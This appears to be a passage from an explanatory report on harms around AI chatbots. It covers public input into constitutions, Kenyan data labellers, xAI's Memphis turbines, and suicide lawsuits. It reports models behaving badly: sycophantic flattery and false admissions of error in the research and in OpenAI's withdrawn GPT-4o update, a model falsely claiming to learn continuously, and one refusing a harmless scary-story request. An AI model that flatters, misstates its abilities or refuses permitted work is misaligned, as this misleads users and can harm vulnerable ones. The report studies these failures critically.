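Between December 2022 and March 2023, the researchers held eight online focus groups with 44 people: 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x participants, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians. Experts on abusive speech first listed insults and stereotypes aimed at each group. The researchers then used a language model to generate conversations on these themes and picked ambiguous ones, partly to avoid exposing participants to needlessly toxic material. Participants rated the chatbot's replies, discussed them with a moderator for 90 minutes and rated them again.

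In one conversation, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate. After the user mentions having worked as a software engineer for five years, the chatbot replies that the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". One participant worried that an answer like this could put somebody off higher education. In another conversation, the chatbot attributes the shortage of African Americans in technology jobs to poor access to computers. One participant called this answer partly correct, but said it left out the worse services that state administrations provide to Black schools.

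Two of the researchers turned such comments into rules. For example, when a participant said a reply seemed judgmental and mean, the researchers wrote that the chatbot should not be rude or judgmental. They merged similar rules into a set of 38, and outside experts checked the wording against what participants had said.

Bergman and colleagues then compared these rules with published ones for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The table shows the share of each set that fell into six of their ten categories. They counted some rules in more than one category.

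| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Impartial | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpful | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humble | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Respecting rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |

The participants' rules put more weight on impartiality and admitting uncertainty. Some were quite specific. Latina/o/x participants did not want the chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens", and African American participants did not want it to infer race from skin colour.

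Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose experiences others often dismiss may have particular reasons to want a careful and impartial chatbot. Their study had no comparison groups from the wider population, so it could not test this. The choice of conversations also influenced the rules. Nobody raised existential risk or human rights as such, but participants were responding to conversations about stereotypes, so their silence is weak evidence of whether they cared about those issues.

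In the study, Bergman and colleagues did not train a model on the 38 rules, and they left open whether rules from communities would reduce harm more effectively than rules from developers.

### A constitution from a public vote

A larger experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), did produce a trained model. Researchers from Anthropic and the San Francisco-based Collective Intelligence Project used a method called Constitutional AI. In this method, a language model compares answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution, and developers use its choices to train the reward model. Until then, researchers at Anthropic had written the constitution themselves.

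Huang and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that was representative in age, gender, income and region. They did not balance it by race because the survey company could not supply that information. They also excluded people who had not recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot tests without this filter had attracted more spam. People who had barely heard of chatbots therefore had no say, although they may also deal with organisations that use chatbots.

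Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start. Of the 1,127 statements submitted, 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they thought a constitution could not control, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

The voting platform, Polis, sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. To measure consensus, the researchers multiplied the groups' levels of agreement:

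score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off only so that the public constitution would contain 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which produced 75 principles.

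About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version had more about objectivity and adapting to people with disabilities. Its emphasis on impartiality weakens Bergman and colleagues' explanation of their own result, because a broad sample of Americans wanted something similar.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, on a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The differences were relatively small, according to Stanford HAI. The models were almost equal in language, mathematics and helpfulness.

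Raters' scores for harmlessness favoured the model trained on the company's constitution by 22 points. On the chess-style scale the researchers used, a model with that lead would win about 53 per cent of comparisons. The researchers call the difference only just significant but also describe the models as equivalent on this measure. They label the same scores "harmfulness" in their table, so it is not entirely certain which model did better.

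The public model's answers to opinion polls were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans at every point on the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give opinions more often, which would fit the principles about objectivity. People may want a chatbot to be impartial rather than to share their views.

Some of the principles that participants voted for had effects they may not have expected. One principle favours the "least scary" response, and the public model refused a request for a scary story about death. Another favours signs of learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the model claimed to learn and improve continuously, which is hard to reconcile with the principles about truthfulness. Participants had not seen examples of how a model might apply the principles, and the researchers had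 no method for deciding between principles that conflict.

### The limits of consultation

In both projects, the researchers made the rules, using opinions from the people they consulted. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that their process was not fully participatory, because participants did not propose rules or control what the study produced. Participants in the public vote could write statements, but the researchers decided which to discard, where to set the cut-off and how to phrase the result. They made arbitrary choices less likely by having several people do the merging independently, and they published the data so that others could check their work.

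*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the vote as "a kind of rule by the majority". This is only partly fair. If everyone in the larger opinion group (reported as 708 voters) agreed with a statement but only 60 per cent of the smaller group (reported as 386) did, about 86 per cent of all voters would support it, yet it would score only 0.60 and fail.

But the score protects groups that vote alike, and an affected community may not be one of those groups. If a community made up a tenth of each opinion group and all its members rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.81 and become part of the constitution. The paper does not show whether this happened, because the researchers did not break down the votes by demographic group. They wanted to protect privacy and avoid claiming to speak for any group.

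A minority also needs broad support for anything it wants to add, though the principle on disability shows that it can sometimes get this. The researchers included "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" among their initial statements, but no such principle is in the final 75, and they do not explain why. Two opposed statements about individual liberty and the common good both failed for lack of consensus. The 75 principles include choosing the response that is "most acceptable" and the one that has "the most good qualities", which few people could object to. A consensus rule tends to select statements like these and leave difficult disagreements to the model or the company.

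The company also decides what happens to the result. The instructions told voters they would "play a part in the decision-making processes" at a leading AI laboratory, but the design did not oblige Anthropic to use their constitution in a product. The vote also did not cover whether to release a model or whom to sell it to. The voters had no power comparable to a union's ability to refuse to sign an agreement it dislikes. Huang and colleagues recognise part of this problem and warn that their method could distract from public input into a company's organisation and governance.

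People at the Stanford workshop raised similar doubts about the focus groups. They questioned whether a leading AI developer could make its rules legitimate through a process it ran, and whether advocacy groups should take part. They also asked who had chosen the categories, and whether the white working class, for instance, should have been among them. The speakers shared some of the concern about private companies leading democratic projects. But the focus group participants had reported that the process helped them feel empowered.

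A developer can reply that somebody has to choose the rules, and that an unrestricted vote might be worse for minorities. The experts who reviewed the focus groups' rules did find some tension with human rights and legal considerations. These concerns are a good reason to limit what a vote can decide, but a weaker reason to let the company set the limits, since a court, a legislature or an independent body could also do so.

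### Work since 2024

Much of the later research is about pluralistic alignment, which aims to accommodate people with different values instead of fitting a model to one average. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes population-proportional alignment, in which each group's influence on the model reflects its share of the population. In the earlier example, the minority's answer would appear 20 per cent of the time, whatever penalty an engineer chose. That is a clear improvement on 0.4 per cent, but if the majority's answer humiliates the minority, its members would still see it four times out of five, because a group's influence does not depend on how badly an answer hurts its members.

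*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes other methods that try to identify several types of rater and model each separately. These could help a chatbot learn that two groups disagree, provided developers collect rankings of three or more answers. They could therefore help groups whose raters are outvoted, but they cannot help a group with no raters in the data.

Researchers have also questioned whether writing better principles is enough. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained on a constitution follows each principle in it. Huang and colleagues had reported only indirect evidence, such as differences in how their two models answered selected questions. Without a direct test, a community could get a principle into the constitution and be unable to tell whether the model follows it.

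Public input has reached at least one family of released models. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle to Claude's constitution to encourage respect for disability rights, drawn from its research on Collective Constitutional AI. The public constitution from that research had 75 principles, and Anthropic decided what to take from it. To show how much influence the public has on a particular model, a company would need to publish the rules it used, identify which came from the public and explain why it rejected others.

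## Data workers in Kenya and residents of Memphis

Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked people how a chatbot should behave. To make ChatGPT less offensive, OpenAI used a contractor whose employees in Nairobi read descriptions of abuse, and some say the work made them ill. In Memphis, Tennessee, residents near the data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complain about the gas turbines that supply the electricity. Both are examples of what Raji and Dobbe call "harms of production".

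### How OpenAI's filter works

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the problem the workers helped to solve. GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, had been trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and it sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. Even hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean that text by hand. OpenAI therefore trained a second model as a filter, which could check ChatGPT's answers before users saw them and help to remove toxic passages from the training text of later models.

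*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a filter of this kind. The researchers defined five categories of undesired text (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and three severe subcategories, such as sexual content involving minors. People labelled passages according to these definitions. The researchers then replaced the final layer of a GPT model with eight small networks, one for each category and subcategory, and trained the model on the labelled passages. The filter gives each new passage eight scores, and a developer can block passages that score too highly.

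Harmful text is rare in ordinary use. In one sample, only about one in 2,500 user prompts concerned self-harm. To save labour, the researchers used an early version of the filter to pick out passages with high or borderline scores for people to label, then retrained the filter and repeated the process. In a test of this technique, called active learning, about 40 per cent of the selected passages contained something undesired, compared with 3.4 per cent of random ones.

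Active learning probably makes each shift harder to bear. A labeller would read two or three harmful passages out of 70 chosen at random, but 28 out of 70 chosen by active learning. Labellers don't have to read more harmful text to produce a given number of harmful examples, but they lose most of the harmless text in between. Markov and colleagues do not name their contractors, so these proportions may not match what Sama's workers read.

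The researchers also tried synthetic examples. The table rates the filter's performance on real user traffic from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more harmful passages and flagging fewer harmless ones.

| Category | Public text | Synthetic examples added | Labelled user traffic also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
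| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Labelled user traffic made by far the largest difference. The comparison is a little unfair to synthetic text, because the researchers had designed the synthetic examples mainly to stop the filter from treating any mention of a minority as hateful. In another experiment, however, they generated twice as many examples as they had labelled ones and labelled them according to the prompts, and the filter got worse. Both results come from 2022 and GPT-3, so they help explain why OpenAI wanted human labels then but are weaker evidence of how many it would need now.

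### Pay, exposure and injury at Sama

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. About three dozen people did the work. Perrigo saw hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers, who stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods. The companies disputed parts of his account.

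| | Workers and documents | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Set no targets |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Sama's responsibility |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions at any time | Understood that Sama offered individual sessions |

A labeller has about two minutes for each passage at 250 passages a shift, and nearly eight minutes at 70. Some passages ran to more than 1,000 words. Sama would not say which jobs paid near $3.74 an hour. Most of the workers were junior labellers, who earned a basic salary of $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour.

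OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also covered premises, benefits and supervisors. Sama has also said it paid four times the local minimum wage, according to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Kenya has no universal minimum wage, so the claim depends on which minimum Sama meant.

All four workers told Perrigo that the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene of abuse he had read about. Richard Mathenge, who did the same work, told TIME, "We were dealing with serious trauma." This testimony is credible, but it comes from a handful of people and no clinician assessed the whole group, so it cannot show how many were injured or how badly. Sama recognised that the material was risky, since it offered therapy and paid extra for explicit content.

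In February 2022, Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for a separate OpenAI project and delivered 1,400 of them. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened them. Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months before the contracts were due to end.

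Sama told Perrigo that the request for illegal images was the reason. Workers said their managers had blamed an earlier press investigation of Sama's moderation work for Facebook. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya ChatGPT content moderators decry toll of AI model training*, a spokesperson later said the company wanted to concentrate on labelling for computer vision.

Most of the labellers moved to other work that didn't pay the $70 bonus, and the rest lost their jobs. One worker recalls that when managers said they no longer wanted to expose staff to such content, the staff answered that the job was how they provided for their families.

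### Petitions, lawsuits and unions

In 2023 former labellers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate Sama, similar firms and the Ministry of Labour, complaining that American companies use outsourcing to "export harmful and dangerous work to Kenyan youth", according to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*. They also wanted the law to treat exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard. Some said they had post-traumatic stress disorder. OpenAI referred to "challenging work" in its reply, as ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya's 'toxic work' petition* reports.

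Parliament may never have considered the petition. It is not among the 102 listed in the Kenyan National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026), though the list skips some petition numbers and may be incomplete. The tracker also shows that parliament can act on digital work. Motorcycle riders who work through apps petitioned for legal recognition in September 2024, and the Assembly adopted a committee report on their petition in April 2025.

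The main lawsuits concern other Sama employees, who moderated posts for Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued in 2022, alleging that Sama had dismissed him for trying to form a union. About 185 others sued in 2023 over their dismissal, pay and mental health, and are seeking $1.6 billion. Facebook's owner, Meta, argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it did not operate in Kenya or employ the moderators directly. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the cases against Meta could proceed, but rejected an order that would have kept the moderators paid in the meantime, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* explains.

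Progress since then has been slow. A judge postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026, according to AllAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). In April the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination, which AllAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* calls a key development. The case was back in court on 19 October with the main allegations still undecided, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026). In November a Kenyan campaign group, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

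A win for the Facebook moderators would give the OpenAI labellers a useful precedent, but Kenyan lawmakers could override it. Thirty-five tech workers went to court to challenge a bill that they say would protect outsourcing firms such as Sama from lawsuits, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights*. A separate proposal, described in Radio Generation's *data annotation news*, would give AI companies and their contractors a duty of care towards workers.

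Mathenge was one of 150 workers who voted in 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union. In 2026 the union, the Data Labelers Association and other groups asked for an international convention on platform work that would cover psychological harm, according to The Standard's *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* (2026).

Data workers in Kenya have little bargaining power because the client can leave. In April 2026 Meta ended a large contract with Sama, which then announced 1,108 layoffs. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) quotes a worker who says she and her colleagues were told that the cause was a Swedish newspaper's report on private footage from Meta's smart glasses. She also says the company began looking for whoever had talked to the press.

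### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines at its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said that they had no permits. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Residents, many of them in majority-Black neighbourhoods nearby, had complained for months about worsening air and a persistent stench.

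The county health department approved the 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. The NAACP and a local group appealed, arguing that officials had misclassified the turbines and ignored residents. According to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk's xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025), xAI replied that it followed every rule and called the appeal "politically driven".

A larger dispute concerns Colossus 2, also in Memphis. Its power plant is about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and the turbines there sit on trailers. In 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted that they were "mobile" and "temporary" and required no air permits. According to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026), such turbines can run for up to 12 months. The regulator has since given some of them five more months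 because the permanent turbines, which have permits, are late. It says the temporary turbines comply with state rules.

The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the federal Clean Air Act. In its complaint, it counted at least 27 turbines with at least 495 megawatts of combined capacity. It estimated that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). By October there were 69 turbines, and the NAACP's estimates had risen roughly in proportion, to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, 400 tons of particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde.

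These are the plaintiffs' calculations of what the plant could emit, and the court has not endorsed them. Emissions would be lower if the turbines ran only part of the time. Annual tonnage also doesn't measure residents' exposure, which depends on the wind and their distance from the plant. The NAACP links these pollutants to asthma, heart disease and cancer, but linking a particular resident's illness to the turbines would require air measurements near homes and medical evidence. A permit review would normally require the operator to justify its own figures before building the plant, so the exemption also removed a chance to settle the disagreement.

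In June the US Justice Department joined the case on the company's side and asked the court to end it. The department said the suit threatened national security because the armed forces use a version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, including in operations in Iran, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October, writing that Congress intended to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the Act.

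On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit, and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had taken a similar position in January. The NAACP's claims can proceed, but Brown has not yet decided them or ruled on its request to restrict the turbines during the case. The company said in August that it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

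### What tests of the finished models would show

A technical evaluation of ChatGPT's filter measures how much harmful text it catches and how much harmless text it blocks. Two filters trained on identical labels would get the same scores even if OpenAI had got one set of labels from workers earning $1.32 an hour and the other from workers earning $20. Markov and colleagues looked for unfairness and found that an early version had classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. Their tests could detect harm to people mentioned in the text, but not to the workers who read and labeled it.

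Label accuracy is one indirect clue to workers' health, because exhausted people may make more mistakes. The researchers regularly compared a sample of labels with their own judgements. But a worker can be accurate and still be unwell, and if accuracy fell, the researchers describe clarifying the instructions or retraining the labeller.

Testing Grok would show nothing about its effects on Memphis, because the model would give the same answers if its electricity came from a solar farm. Some laws use the computing power behind a model as a sign of dangerous capability. People near Colossus experience that computing power as noise, fumes and a large new demand for electricity. A legal threshold based on the number of calculations is the same regardless of where a company ran them or what fuel it burned.

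### Who should answer for these harms

A safety researcher can reply that these are matters of labour and environmental law. Researchers who study neural networks aren't trained to diagnose trauma or model air pollution, and they can't inspect a workplace or shut down a turbine. Courts and regulators have the expertise and the authority. The harms are also not unique to AI. A turbine pollutes as much when it powers a steelworks, and moderators were reading and watching abuse for Facebook before ChatGPT existed. If safety researchers took responsibility for everything in the supply chain, they might do it badly and give the responsible officials an excuse to do less.

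For Memphis this is mostly right. The decisive question so far has been whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile, and no model researcher could have helped the judge answer it. Researchers influence how much computing a model needs, but executives choose the site and the power supply. The reply depends on the responsible authorities acting, but here the state regulator required no permits and the federal government tried to stop the lawsuit. That is a good reason to protect the public's right to sue, but it gives model researchers no authority over turbines.

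The reply is much weaker for the labellers, because the harm came from a safety technique and its designers made many of the relevant choices. They wrote the categories, decided how to select passages and held regular sessions to resolve disagreements with the labellers. Markov and colleagues did address the labellers' welfare, writing that counsellors vetted them beforehand, that contractors gave them access to mental health support, and that they could opt out at any time. Markov and colleagues describe regular audits of the labels but no comparable check on whether the contractors kept these promises.

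Pay was the simplest thing to change. OpenAI put the value of its contracts with Sama at about $150,000, which would buy 12,000 hours of work at $12.50 an hour. Paying each worker another $2 an hour would therefore have cost about $24,000 and at least doubled take-home pay, ignoring tax. A researcher who requests labels may not control the purchasing budget, but can ask for a minimum wage in the contract.

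OpenAI told Perrigo it had understood that there would be a limit on exposure to explicit content. Its researchers could have built that limit into the task by capping the number of harmful passages per shift and mixing in harmless ones, which would have slowed the work and raised its cost. They could also have tested whether labellers needed whole stories or only extracts, although extracts sometimes leave out important context. One worker asked OpenAI how to classify a story in which a character's consent was unclear, and an extract might not have shown that ambiguity.

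Workers also need financial support to use the right to opt out. The explicit-content bonus made up almost 30 per cent of a junior labeller's basic pay and bonus combined. If opting out meant losing this bonus, as reassignment did at Sama, a worker with a family might stay despite being unwell. Paying workers the same rate for a period after they leave explicit-content work would make the choice freer.

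Synthetic labels are a more realistic option than they were in 2022. In Constitutional AI, the method behind the public vote on Claude's rules, a model's judgements already replace many human ones. Far fewer people might have to read the material, though some would still have to check a sample, particularly of rare and ambiguous cases. This would also remove jobs, and the labellers in Nairobi objected when Sama took this work away from them. Their petition asked for better protection and proper care, which a developer could provide however many labellers it needed.

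## Chatbots and users at risk of suicide

OpenAI's 2022 filter gave every passage a score for self-harm, so the company could recognise such text before it released ChatGPT. More than 30 lawsuits now accuse OpenAI of harming users or people close to them, and several concern suicides. The allegations below come from families and state governments, and none of these cases has yet produced a finding that a chatbot caused a death. (In the United States, anyone in crisis can call or text 988.)

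### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died that February, aged 14, after using Character.AI, the company's service offering chatbots that play characters. Her main allegations were that the company had failed to prevent an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, which drew him away from his family, and that the platform responded inadequately when he began to express thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*).

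A federal judge refused to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds, and in May 2025 let the claims about defective design and missing warnings proceed. Product liability law covers products, not services. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court decided that the chatbot was a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open.

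In January 2026, before the court ruled on the merits, Garcia settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders. The companies also settled cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court papers did not disclose the terms, according to the Associated Press' *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). Character.AI was bankrupt by October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

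Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in 2025 after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies the allegations and says in a filing, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT contributed to his death, if the death can be attributed to any cause.

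In February 2026 the San Francisco court grouped the Raines' case with 11 others so one judge could manage them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five deaths among the first eight cases, at ages 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, and if the court agrees, many of the product liability claims could fail.

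Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and his estate says that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate's suit continue alongside one that his mother's estate had brought in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only whether both suits could run at once.

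The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, sued OpenAI that October. They allege that ChatGPT had information about his age, that he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that the company alerted no one, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

In the same week, eight state attorneys general filed their own suits, following one by Florida in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they also cite the models' flattery of users as evidence that the company wanted people to become dependent on its models.

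### How many users may be at risk

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how many people are in danger, since few families sue. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives a better figure. It estimates that 0.15 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users, so the estimate implies about 1.2 million people a week (The Decoder, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*).

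The estimate is rough because the signs are rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users, it would add about 800,000 people to the count. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers considerably. OpenAI could also have missed people who hinted at their plans without stating them.

The figure does not show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. But with so many people at risk, even rare failures in its replies could matter.

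### Sycophancy and what raters reward

Many of the lawsuits blame sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. Preference training can encourage it, because people sometimes prefer an answer that confirms what they already think.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user objected to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 2 fell by up to 27 per cent. The chatbots also gave an argument more praise when the user said they liked it.

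To find out whether human judgements were responsible, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for Anthropic. They had a language model describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used these features to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 per cent.

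Sharma and colleagues then used the reward model behind Claude 2 to score replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that came with an explanation usually outscored the agreeable replies, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable replies still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. The agreeable replies had an advantage because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

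Preference training cannot be the whole explanation. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and the training increased only some forms of the behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the origin by testing 13 versions of open models, from the raw model to the released one. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the model's own answer was ahead of the one the user suggested:

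lead = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = lead without the claim − lead with the claim

Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.2, so its lead, the natural log of their ratio, is 1.10. If the user's claim changes these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.35, the lead falls to 0.25, a push of 0.85, but the model keeps its answer. If it had started at 0.5 and 0.3, with a lead of 0.51, the same push would have changed its answer. Counting changed answers therefore mixes up how much a user influences a model with how sure the model was.

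With this measure, Yao and colleagues found that raw models already deferred to claims in a prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable speaker. Giving up an answer when the user objected was largely absent from the raw models but appeared in every version with further training. When the objection named another answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. The models were small and dated from 2024, so the result may not hold for the largest current chatbots.

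Both sets of experiments mostly use factual questions, poems, mathematics and arguments, and neither shows what happens when a frightened or hopeless user wants agreement. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive it. The concept also fits some of the lawsuits better than others. For example, a chatbot that plays a romantic partner for a 14-year-old may harm him without agreeing with anything he believes.

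### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up is a proxy objective because it records whether a user liked a reply, not whether the reply was good for them.

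The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for ChatGPT discouraged it. Managers gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

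Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the update, so this episode cannot explain his death. The withdrawal returned users to the previous version, which was probably the one he had been using. GPT-4o itself stayed in the consumer app until 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

### Tests of replies to users in crisis

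By October 2025 OpenAI had changed how GPT-5 replied to users who mentioned suicide or self-harm, and it published three comparisons.

| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated 630 replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired replies |
| Software scored replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 in August 2025 | 91% met OpenAI's standard, up from 77% |
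| OpenAI estimated results in ordinary use | GPT-5 in August 2025 | 65% fewer replies that fell short |

The newer model did better in all three comparisons, and the clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive evidence because they did not depend on OpenAI's own software. But the company chose the conversations and defined what counted as a good reply. It also published no failure rate for ordinary use. A 65 per cent fall could be from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent, and the difference would be large with over a million people at risk each week. The 9 per cent failure rate in the software test is not an estimate for ordinary use, because OpenAI picked those conversations for their difficulty.

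Clinicians agreed with each other on only 71 to 77 per cent of replies. A score of 91 per cent therefore means replies usually met OpenAI's written standard, though some clinicians would dispute that standard in particular cases.

Long conversations are harder for a model to handle safely. Yao and colleagues cite studies in which repeated objections overturned more of a model's answers than a single objection did. OpenAI says its newest models stayed over 95 per cent reliable in difficult long conversations, but does not explain whether it counted single replies or whole conversations. If each reply were 95 per cent reliable and failures were independent, a user who raised suicide 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one bad reply. Users at risk may return to the subject many times, so a company that tests single replies can become too confident in its model.

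### What could stop a release, and who took part

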